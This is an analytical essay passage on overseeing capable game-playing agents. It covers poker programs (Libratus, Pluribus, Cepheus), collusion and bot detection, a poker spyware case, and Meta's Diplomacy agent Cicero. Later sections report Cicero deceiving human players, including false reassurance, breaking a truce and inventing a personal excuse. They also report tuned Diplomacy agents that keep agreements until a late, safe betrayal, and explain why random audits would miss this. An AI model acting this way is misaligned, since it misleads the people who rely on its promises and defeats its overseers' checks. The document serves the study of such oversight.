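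Over 10,000 hands, the unadjusted standard error would then be about 75 mbb. A player with a true advantage of 47.7 mbb would finish such a match behind about one time in four, so Pluribus's actual loss is not surprising. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage with a one-tailed test at the 5% level, an observer would need

((1.645 + 0.84) × 7,500 / 47.7)² ≈ 153,000 hands.

The professionals played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, usually for four hours a day. At that rate, 153,000 hands would take more than 200 days. With AIVAT, the same test needs about 17,000 hands, which is still more than were played in the match. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports a similar benefit in the two-player game. Its 2021 comparison of scoring methods found that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of almost ten.

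AIVAT needs the program's own probabilities, so an overseer depends on the developer for most of the reduction in variance. An observer who knows only the odds of the deal can use an older method called MIVAT. According to Kim and Sandholm, MIVAT lowered the standard deviation by up to about 23% in heads-up no-limit poker, which reduces the number of hands needed by roughly 40%.

The overseer also has to trust whoever chose the estimates. Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates after the fact on the published Pluribus hands. With one set, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other sets, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence both that Pluribus had won and that it had lost. They consider the original Pluribus result correct, but conclude that evaluators must commit to the estimates before they see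 any data. An overseer who receives an adjusted score from a developer should ask for proof that the developer committed to the estimates beforehand.

### What the professionals had to work with

The professionals oversaw Libratus only as its opponents, but they had advantages that few real overseers would have. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), Brown recalls that the organisers gave the players a log at the end of each day showing every hand Libratus had held. Without such a log, he estimates, a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands.

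The logs removed the sampling error that comes from studying only the hands shown at the end, but the professionals still lost, perhaps partly because they had too little data. A day's play produced about 6,000 hands across a vast number of situations, and estimating a single bluffing rate to within a percentage point takes about 7,200 bets. The logs also showed only what Libratus did with the cards it had, not the probabilities behind its choices. In the later rounds, Libratus randomly shifted its bet sizes by up to 8% from one hand to the next, which made hands harder to compare. And the closer a strategy is to equilibrium, the less an opponent can exploit it, however well they understand it.

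Brown and Sandholm credit the professionals with an ability to find potential weaknesses, and the program's overnight repairs relied on it. But a professional who used an uncovered bet size often enough to profit from it also marked it for repair. An overseer who tests an agent that keeps learning faces the same problem, because each test can help the agent correct its behaviour or hide it better.

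The prize rules did not encourage cooperation either. The organisers guaranteed each player $20,000 and divided the other $120,000 according to how far each had outperformed the worst of the four, so a player who shared a discovery with the team could lose money by it.

The players who faced Pluribus had less information. They saw each other only under aliases, and the organisers asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, so they could not compare notes away from the table. They could not use software to help them during play, and they did not learn their luck-adjusted results until the end. However, they knew which player was Pluribus and could track its habits from day to day.

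Pluribus's fairly steady results over the 12 days rule out a large weakness that the players discovered early and used often, but not a smaller one. Brown and Sandholm go further and infer that the humans found no weakness to exploit, but the results are too noisy to show this. Each half of the match has a standard error of about 35 mbb, so the difference between the halves has one of about 50. Pluribus's win rate could have fallen between the halves by 48 mbb, as much as its overall win rate, without the drop being statistically significant.

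The players' comments agree with Brown and Sandholm's interpretation. Jason Les, who played against both programs, felt "very hopeless", according to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Pluribus (poker bot)*. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, reports that Ferguson found it hard to pin Pluribus down to any kind of hand, as one would expect with a program that balances its actions across all the hands it could hold. Ferguson may also have limited his losses without reading Pluribus any better than Elias did. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations, although they also mention luck and skill as possible explanations. An overseer can use a similar rule and reject whatever they cannot assess, but they will also reject some good work.

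### Moves that looked like mistakes

Libratus surprised the professionals most with its overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Brown says people typically bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional holding the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

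The formula for bluffing on the last round helps to explain why. When a player bets $10,000 into a $200 pot, the share of such bets that should be bluffs is 10,000/20,200, or just under half. The opponent has to call only about 2% of the time to keep bluffs from making a profit, but each call risks $10,000. The formula is only an approximation for real hands.

Good players had ignored large overbets as a tactic because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. An overseer who judged Libratus by accepted standards would have marked some of its best moves as errors. The same problem arises in any task where the agent is better than the people who set the standards. Treating unusual moves as suspicious will raise false alarms about good ones, but an overseer who learns to accept whatever a strong agent does may also accept its real mistakes.

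Pluribus's play supported one human convention and departed from another. During training it gradually stopped "limping", which means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising, except in the seat that has already paid half of that bet. Most professionals also consider limping a mistake. But Pluribus made far more "donk bets" than professionals do. A donk bet opens a betting round after the same player ended the previous round with a call, and players traditionally regard it as poor play. Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's frequent donk bets as evidence against this view. Their argument is plausible, but a strong program can also have weaknesses that its opponents fail to exploit.

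Brown says that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, and that professionals now routinely train with poker programs. Jimmy Chou, who also played against both programs, said he picked up something new to use in his own game whenever he faced Pluribus. These are only the recollections of one developer and one player, but they suggest that people can learn from an agent they can't beat. If so, the capability gap may narrow during an experiment, and researchers would need to measure it more than once.

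### Bluffs without claims

Libratus and Pluribus sent no messages to their opponents, and no principal relied on reports from either program. The matches therefore demonstrate a capability gap under controlled conditions, but they provide no data on how well a person can tell a true report from a false one. The final margin doesn't measure oversight either, because a professional could understand a program's bluffing perfectly and still be unable to profit from it.

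The developers were far better placed to study the bluffs than the players were. Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus's strategy as built from stored regrets and search, although Dharna and colleagues call Libratus a neural-network-based agent. A researcher can read the probability of each action from a strategy of the kind Brown and Sandholm describe. The strategy is hard to understand because it is so large and has to be recalculated during play. The simplified game behind the Pluribus blueprint allows about 665 million different sequences of actions, before taking the cards into account, which is too many for anyone to read through.

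Pluribus also tracks the probability that each player, including itself, holds each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, from the viewpoint of an outsider who sees only the actions. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that everyone follows the strategy it has computed. An auditor with access to them could measure how misleading a bet was by comparing what a well-informed opponent should have believed after it with the hand Pluribus held. But the comparison would reveal little about intent, because Pluribus calculates its actions for all possible hands together, so a bluff with weak cards comes out of the same calculation as a bet with strong ones.

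Other games without conversation also give overseers only moves to judge. In Stratego, for example, two players move pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and a player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. Perolat and colleagues' *DeepNash* (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a program to play the game by trial and error. A strong Stratego program could give researchers another capability gap to work with, along with a full record of the hidden pieces.

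## Checking poker play for weaknesses, collusion and hidden programs

Poker play can be checked for weaknesses, collusion and hidden programs without the player explaining anything. A researcher who has a poker program's policy can calculate its weaknesses, while a professional playing against it has to find them one hand at a time. An online poker site doesn't have access to its customers' strategies, but it has a record of every hand and can search it for players who collude or accounts that a program plays.

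### Calculating the best reply

The most exact check finds the best reply, which is the strategy that wins the most against the program's fixed policy. The calculation works backwards from the last decisions in the game. At each of the adversary's information sets, the researcher weights every hand the program could hold by the probability that the program would have acted as it did with that hand. The researcher uses these weights to calculate the average result of each available action, picks the action with the highest average, and carries that value back to the decision before it.

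In Kuhn poker, if the first player bets with every J and every K, the best reply includes calling with every Q, because calling averages zero while folding loses a chip. Continuing this calculation back to the start of the game gives the exploitability of the first player's policy.

Heads-up limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Researchers long thought it too large for this calculation, until a faster method appeared in 2011. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) used that method to check a program called Cepheus and said they had "essentially" solved the game.

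By this they meant that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. They imagined an adversary who plays the best reply without a single mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so luck alone would hide an advantage smaller than

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand

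at least one time in 20. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, just under this threshold of 1 mbb. It took 68.5 days of computation on 200 machines and almost 11 terabytes of storage.

Bowling and colleagues then had Cepheus play earlier programs whose exploitability they could also calculate. Most came from their own university, including the Hyperborean series and Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008.

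| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version had, but its exploitability was 65% higher. Its developers had solved the game in fragments, using a technique that offers no guarantee against a best reply. Anyone who looked only at match results would have counted the new version as an improvement. Each match in the table took two million hands, and Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have a margin of error of 31 mbb, which is larger than any loss in the table.

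### Local best response

Nobody could calculate an exact best reply in no-limit hold'em, where players can choose among thousands of bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an adversary that needs less computation. It plays ordinary hands against the program but can look up how the program would act with any cards.

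1. At the start of a hand, the adversary treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, the adversary multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. On its own turn, the adversary calculates its chance of winning if both players check or call until the end.
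4. For each bet it is considering, it looks up how often the program would fold, and recalculates its chance of winning against the hands that would stay in.
5. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, or folds if no action has a positive one.

Let *P* be the pot, *c* the amount the adversary must add to call and *a* the extra amount it bets. If the program folds with probability *f*, and the adversary beats the remaining hands with probability *w*, the bet is worth

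*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*)(*c* + *a*)].

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, the adversary has no bet to call, and its chance of winning is 30%. Checking is worth 3 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the adversary would win 20% of the time when called, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (4 − 8) = 4.4 chips, so the adversary bluffs.

The adversary follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response would. Its winnings therefore estimate a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling ran it against four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016.

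| Program | Loss when the adversary can only fold or call (mbb) | Loss when it can use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and each program lost more than four times that. Yet fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three programs of 2016 when they played each other. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but was more exploitable.

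A program, at least one built like these, can therefore win matches despite having very large faults. The adversary that found the faults was a crude player that looked one action ahead and ignored all later betting. It still won at least 407 mbb even when it could never bet. Its advantage came from knowing each program's policy, which the program's opponents in the competition did not know.

Most of the losses came from the programs treating similar hands as identical. The adversary won most of its money with bets the programs had prepared for, so unfamiliar bet sizes were not the main problem. Libratus stopped grouping similar hands in the later betting rounds, which should have removed much of this weakness, but its victory over the professionals does not show that it did.

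A good result against this adversary is weak evidence of safety, because the result can depend on which actions the adversary uses. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not group cards but whose strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all in. When the adversary used only those actions, the adversary lost 536 mbb, although an exact best reply with the same actions would have won 90. When the adversary could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403.

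The overseer of a working language model may be able to do part of this by sampling its actions repeatedly, as in Kuhn poker. The poker adversary also works with estimates. With only ten samples at each point, it won 1,981 mbb against the program with few bet sizes. But it also needs a complete list of what the agent might privately know, which in hold'em is 1,326 pairs of cards, and a payoff for every outcome, and few real tasks come with either.

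### Finding partners

A player can also gain by secretly cooperating with someone else at the table. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) distinguishes collusion from cheating. Two players who tell each other their cards are cheating, because the rules do not give them that information. An example of collusion is two players re-raising whenever their partner raises, whatever cards they hold, which forces others out of the pot even though each raise is legal.

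Mazrooei and colleagues look for collusion without needing a description of what it looks like. They first estimate how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand by letting a computed strategy finish the hand for everyone. Each action changes these expected winnings, and the sum of the changes that one player's actions cause for another measures how much the first player helped or hurt the second. In their three-player example, A and B have the following effects in one hand.

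| | Effect of A's actions | Effect of B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| On A | −3 | +13 |
| On B | +8 | −6 |
| On C | −5 | −7 |

These numbers give two scores. The total impact score adds up the effects of A's and B's actions on themselves and each other: −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score adds up how much better each treated the other than C: (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. A and B both lost from their own actions and gained from each other's, which is suspicious if it continues over many hands.

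Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with confirmed colluders, so they created 14 artificial players. These included two colluding pairs, one strong and one weak, in which each player played as if 90% of its partner's winnings were its own. Every possible group of three played a million hands of a shortened form of limit hold'em. Both colluding pairs ranked in the top four of the 91 possible pairs on both scores, with either of two methods of estimating expected winnings. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for suspiciously large winners would have missed them.

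The scores also flagged innocent players. The researchers included some players that always acted as if they were helping the person to their left or right, to imitate poor players whose mistakes happen to benefit someone. A pair of these had the highest marginal impact, about 120 mbb, compared with 109 for the strong colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore propose using the scores to decide whom human experts should investigate first.

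They found that both colluding pairs still ranked in the top four with 100,000 hands per group, and they note that professionals often play over 400,000 hands a year online. This comparison makes detection look easier than it is, because each pair appeared in 12 groups. Its score therefore rested on 1.2 million hands played together, and real partners rarely share a table that often. The artificial colluders also did nothing to avoid detection.

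A poker site has the hidden cards this method requires. Someone overseeing several AI agents, such as one that writes code and another that reviews it, may have a full log of their actions but rarely has an estimate of what each action was worth to each agent. In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) instead use mutual information, which measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's. They report that it indicates collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in poker. It might suit AI agents better, but two copies of one model could behave alike without colluding.

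### Bots on poker sites

Online poker sites prohibit bots (programs that play in place of a person) and real-time assistance (software that advises a human player during a hand). They also act against people who play several accounts at one table. The podcast Darknet Diaries describes a player who did this, which let him see some of the cards his opponents did not hold. Other players reported him, and the site called the police. He pleaded guilty to some of the charges and received 15 months in prison, an independent confirmation that few cases get.

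Most figures on enforcement come from the operators, and outsiders cannot check them. According to UKNIP's *Will AI Help or Hurt Poker Players*, partypoker closed 291 fraudulent accounts in 2024, while 888poker banned 161 in 2023 for bots or real-time assistance and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 players. PokerStars has 50 people reviewing accounts alongside automated systems, and claims to detect 95% of cases before any player complains. That percentage presumably covers only known cases, so a bot that neither the site nor any player noticed would not lower it.

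Bot makers adapt to these checks. In *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024) investigated Bot Farm Corporation, a group founded in Siberia by mathematically talented students. Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation* adds that the group absorbed rivals and sold franchises. UKNIP reports that the group's software imitated mouse movements, wrote plausible chat messages and varied the time it took to act. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Chellel said that anyone who has played online has probably faced a bot without knowing it, though nobody outside the sites has the data to test that claim either.

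A poker site's count of bots can differ widely from outsiders' counts, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) reports that an anonymous analyst studied three months of tournaments on the site QQPK and concluded that bots had played about 17.5 million of 24 million player-hands. The analyst published the names of 11,469 suspected accounts. QQPK had banned 724 accounts three days earlier, and a separate group of forum users had flagged 2,587.

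No one has verified the analyst's figures, but the analyst did run a control on a similar amount of data from PokerStars. The same filters flagged no accounts, and much looser ones flagged three, which looked like those of ordinary recreational players. This suggests that the filters rarely flag humans. It also suggests that they miss other kinds of bot, since PokerStars reports banning hundreds of accounts. Without a list of confirmed bots, nobody can calculate how often the filters flag humans or miss bots.

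### A player who could see the cards

In late September 2026, a security researcher known as WolfSec revealed that an attacker had been spying on the screens of high-stakes players. According to Infobae's *Asistente de IA descubrió un programa espía que dejaba ver las cartas* (2026), a summary of an investigation by Wired, the attacker hid the spyware in two programs that help people play at several tables at once. One victim found it by accident while using the AI assistant Claude to repair a database of poker statistics. Claude found that the spyware had captured the victim's screen 11 times, and that the same opponent was at the table for 10 of them.

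The scale of the attack remains uncertain. *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement* (Sofen, 2026) reports that one of the affected software companies knew of only about 30 targeted players. WolfSec, however, estimates that the software reached more than a thousand users. Engadget's *Hacker may have stolen millions in a malware attack* notes that the suspect has not been charged with a crime.

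Before anyone had discovered the spyware, one site banned the suspect because of an abnormally high win rate and unusual play. Patrick Howard, a coach, reviewed 32,780 hands and alerted another site, GGPoker, in early September. GGPoker didn't reply until the story broke, when it told him there had been no conclusive proof at the time.

A win rate alone is hard to interpret. If results vary as much from hand to hand as they did in the Pluribus match, a win rate over 32,780 hands has a standard error of about 41 mbb, close to the 50 mbb that professionals hope to win from weaker players. Only an extreme result would stand out, and anyone who searches thousands of accounts for extreme results will find some that are due to luck. Bowling and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of people who had played Cepheus by using half of each person's hands to rank the players and the other half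 to measure how well each tier did.

A site can run a sharper test because it knows every player's cards. An honest player's decision cannot depend on cards they have not seen. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets with every K and one J in three. A second player with Q who can see the opponent's card will call every J and fold to every K. This player calls a quarter of all bets, which is close enough to the equilibrium rate of a third to attract little attention. Sorting the player's calls and folds by the opponent's card would expose them almost immediately, unless they deliberately made some wrong decisions.

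Americas Cardroom (2026) announced that its network had reviewed more than two million hands from players whose devices had the spyware, including about 200,000 played by the suspect. It found no evidence that anyone had used knowledge of hidden cards on its tables, but closed the suspect's account, citing information from other operators. It did not publish the hands or explain how it had tested them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspect played honestly there or the test was too weak to detect cheating.

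In October, GGPoker banned players from running third-party software alongside its own, including the tracking programs that outside analysts use to collect hands. The ban addresses a real security risk, but Mullan reports that it also leaves few people other than the operators able to examine the data. Outside evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem when a developer keeps the logs to itself. Unlike a poker site, a developer can run the hidden-card test as an experiment, by changing information the agent is not supposed to have, such as the answer key to an evaluation, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

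## Cicero, a Diplomacy agent with recorded intentions

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, negotiates in English and makes promises about its next moves, which Libratus and Pluribus never did. Each time it writes a message, it also computes the moves it intends to make. An overseer with a log of these intended moves can compare them with what Cicero promised, which is rarely possible with a human player.

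### Planning with human habits in mind

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that Cicero could not learn the game only by playing against itself, as the poker programs did, because self-play can settle on conventions that human allies do not share. One of their earlier methods produced superhuman play in two-player Diplomacy but did poorly against several humans, even in a version without messages. Cicero therefore starts from an imitation model trained on records of online games to predict what people would do, given the board and the conversation so far.

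Cicero then assumes that each player wants a good result but will not stray far from human habits. In the formula it uses, a player chooses a policy *π* to maximise

*U*(*π*) = *u*(*π*) − *λ* *D*(*π* ∥ *τ*),

where *u*(*π*) is the player's expected score against the other players' predicted policies, and *τ* is the imitation model's policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as *π* departs from *τ*. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

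An algorithm called piKL finds these policies by repeated calculation. On each round, it gives every move *a* a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the move so far. Suppose the imitation model gives an ally an 80% chance of keeping a truce and a 20% chance of attacking, and an attack would add 0.05 to the ally's expected score, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. With *λ* = 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 23%. With *λ* = 0.03, it rises to 57%. Cicero considers a range of values, because some players follow human habits more closely than others.

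For its own moves, Cicero uses a much smaller penalty. It picks the action that maximises

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*), with *λ* = 0.003.

This formula determines how strongly a promise affects Cicero's choice of moves. Suppose Cicero has agreed to a truce, and the imitation model predicts that a human in its place would be 99 times as likely to keep the truce as to attack. The penalty for attacking is 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. Cicero will therefore attack if doing so raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. For comparison, the average player scores 14.3%. The promise affects the choice only because people usually keep a truce after such a conversation.

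### From plan to message

What the developers call an intent consists of the moves Cicero plans for itself and the moves it proposes for the recipient of a message. For the recipient, Cicero chooses whichever of the fairly likely moves would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message to fit the intent, the board and the conversation. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message may ask for that support.

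The language model learned this connection from almost 13 million messages between human players, some of whom were lying. Nobody had recorded what the players intended, so the developers trained another model to infer which moves each message implied. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that they first removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from this second model's training data. They scored each turn by how likely a player was to complain afterwards with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". On a test set of 194 messages, the inferred moves included the human-labelled ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

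The language model still trained on lies, but their labels usually showed the moves the liar had promised. If a player offered to support an attack and then didn't, the label would show the support. The model therefore learned to describe the moves in the intent it was given, whether or not the player who wrote the original message had meant to make them.

Before Cicero sends a message, three main filters check it.

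1. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. They rejected 53% of the messages Cicero generated in its games against people.
2. An intent filter rejects messages that make Cicero's own planned moves look less likely.
3. A value filter compares eight possible messages when the choice between them matters enough. It estimates how the recipient would respond to each one and drops the three that would leave Cicero worst off.

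The developers added the value filter because a message that faithfully described Cicero's plan could warn a player of an attack.

After each message that Cicero sends or receives, it calculates its plan again. When the turn ends, it plays the most recent one.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after eight game years. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and came second among the 19 who played at least five.

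These results are good evidence that Cicero was more capable than the average player in the league, but not that it was more capable than the best ones. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of short turns also helped Cicero by keeping players from noticing its mistakes, and they expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder for it.

The developers did not tell the players that a program was in their games, because they expected people to treat a known program differently. The website mentioned only in general terms that it took part in AI research. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to work out which opponent was the program so that they could attack it. No message sent during the league games suggested that anyone had identified Cicero. Its opponents were therefore less wary than an overseer should be, since an overseer normally knows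 that the agent is a machine.

### Comparing messages with plans

With a record of Cicero's intents, an overseer can check each message twice, against the plan at the time and against the final orders.

| Message fits the plan when sent | Message fits the final orders | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cicero kept its word |
| Yes | No | Cicero changed its plan after sending the message |
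| No | No | The message was false from the start |
| No | Yes | The message was false when sent, but the plan later changed to fit it |

The second and third rows are both broken commitments.

An overseer can use Cicero's intent to test whether a promise was sincere without settling whether Cicero has a mind. Some researchers doubt that an AI system can have intentions, and in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You*, Hendler argues that a generative AI system cannot lie because lying requires an intention to make someone believe something untrue. This argument is less convincing for Cicero than for an ordinary chatbot, because Cicero's intent shapes the message and, unless Cicero replaces it, determines the orders, even if it is not an intention in the human sense.

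The record has three weaknesses. First, the language model does not always follow the intent. Two expert players from the development team checked unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% of them consistent with the plan. In a separate test on 1,013 messages from an early version, the intent filter caught 13 of 20 contradictions and also rejected 24% of the other messages. If the filter works equally well on both sets of messages, between 1% and 3% of the messages that passed it would still contradict the plan. Both tests were small, so this is a rough estimate.

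Cicero plans only the current turn. Its intent includes moves for later turns, but they come from the imitation model, which predicts what a human would do. If Cicero promises not to attack next year, an overseer will find no planned moves to compare with the promise.

Cicero did not always have a single plan. To save time in the league, its developers used a separate machine for the conversation with each player and another to update the orders. These machines worked independently, and a new message from one player did not interrupt work on a message to another. An overseer would need to know which plan the conversation machine had used for a particular message, because the plan for the orders might already have changed.

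### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" in a game where dishonesty is common. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said they had designed it to "never intentionally backstab", in that its messages matched its plans at the time, although those plans sometimes changed. Adam Lerer, another developer, said one practical reason for avoiding deception was that Cicero was not very good at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation.

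Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute these claims on the basis of transcripts. Their main examples are:

1. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that it was ready to attack.
2. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
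3. After a technical fault had put Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The paper received wide coverage when the journal *Patterns* published it in 2024. In Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*, Park argued that such examples might look trivial but that the underlying problems could soon have serious consequences. A Meta spokesperson replied that Cicero was purely a research project and that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy. This reply concerns what Cicero means for other AI systems and does not answer the charge that it deceived the people it played with.

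Lewis's explanation, that Cicero changes its mind, fits the attack on Russia best. Cicero may have planned to keep the agreement at first, then found that an attack would gain more than it lost to the small penalty for unlikely moves. Cicero's own explanation is not good evidence of its reasons, because the language model wrote it. Brown and colleagues report that their model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves. An overseer with the log could check Cicero's explanation by looking up the probability it had assigned to a Russian attack.

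The case of England is harder to explain this way. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already agreed on the attack with Germany when it reassured England. They claim that it created a false alliance in advance, but the order of the messages does not prove this. Cicero recalculated its moves after every message, so it may have dropped the plan to attack and then returned to it. The attack may also have belonged to a later turn, for which Cicero had no considered plan, or the intent filter may have missed a contradiction. Because Cicero reasoned about messages only in terms of the current turn, it is unlikely to have planned a betrayal over several turns. The intent behind the message to England would help decide between these explanations. If that intent already included a move against England in the North Sea, the reassurance was false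 when Cicero sent it.

Cicero can also mislead people without contradicting its plan. The value filter estimates how the recipient will respond to a message, assuming the recipient does not know Cicero's planned moves. If Cicero intends to attack England, a friendly message that leads England to leave its coast undefended will score better than one that prompts England to defend it. The filter had limited influence because the developers set it to apply about 15% of the time and to remove only the worst messages, but it still selected messages for their effect on the recipient.

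A change of plans can't explain the girlfriend story, because the story wasn't about Cicero's planned moves. Players in the training data often chatted about their personal lives, and Brown and colleagues knew that the model invented such details. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to make this less common. Imitation of human chat is therefore a simpler explanation than an attempt to win trust, although the story may have helped Cicero win trust.

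The two sides also define deception differently. The developers' defense of Cicero's honesty holds only if deception means sending a message that contradicts the sender's current plan. Under this definition, an agent that sincerely planned to keep every promise but always found a reason to break it would count as perfectly honest.

Park and colleagues define deception much as strategic deception is defined, but they require only a regular pattern of causing false beliefs, and the system need not have beliefs or goals. By this definition, Cicero can deceive people even if every message matches its plan, but the critics have to show that it does so regularly, and a few striking exchanges are not enough to establish how often it happened in 40 games. Park and colleagues also expect an honest commitment to be both sincere when made and kept afterwards. The attack on Russia fails this test whatever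 Cicero had planned.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later gathered more systematic evidence from 24 games between Cicero and human players. Cicero's components can also help detect deception by others. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's model of the value of positions to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

Someone who relies on a promise loses just as much whether it was false from the start or broken later, but the two problems need different remedies. If messages contradict the plan, the developer can improve the language model or its filters. If the plan changes too easily, the developer can increase the penalty or make the agent announce each change. In the truce example, a penalty ten times as large would keep Cicero from attacking unless attacking gained it about 14 percentage points. It would also make Cicero follow human habits, including bad ones, more closely in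 every other decision.

### Agreements and punishments between programs

An agent may also keep its promises because other players punish it for breaking them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues tested this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using Diplomacy programs that make formal agreements instead of chatting. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and in the other, they could agree on a specific action for every unit they controlled. The programs simulated the next turn under possible agreements and looked for ones that benefited both sides.

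Kramár and colleagues compared six kinds of agent.

| Agent | How it treats agreements |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every agreement |
| Simple Deviator | Makes agreements, then ignores them when choosing its moves |
| Conditional Deviator | Looks for its best moves on the assumption that its partner will keep the agreement |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps agreements, but stops negotiating with anyone who has broken one |
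| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps agreements, but tries to harm anyone who has broken one |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps agreements until breaking one looks profitable and safe, then acts like a Conditional Deviator |

Baseline Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that could not communicate. But they were easy to exploit, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as they did. The Simple Deviator also beat them, even though it made no calculation about its partner's trust. A victim could not tell from one broken agreement whether the other program had exploited its trust or merely ignored the agreement, because the difference, as with Cicero, lies in how the program chose its moves.

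Refusing to negotiate with deviators reduced their advantage, and punishing them worked better. After player *j* breaks an agreement, a Sanctioning Agent *i* chooses moves to maximise

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ are the two players' estimated chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues set *α* to 1, so the agent will give up two percentage points of its own chances to take five from the deviator. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

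Kramár and colleagues then tuned the Learned Deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It broke its first agreement only when the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. In the version with peace agreements, this happened on average on turn 82, and the average game lasted 101 turns. It kept 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke an agreement, although it was probably already doing well in many of them.

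The Learned Deviator's high cooperation rate hides opportunism, a risk Xie and colleagues warned about. An overseer who checked 100 of its agreements at random would find no violation about 82% of the time, and violations would be even harder to find by checking only the early turns. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes use a similar strategy, keeping their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

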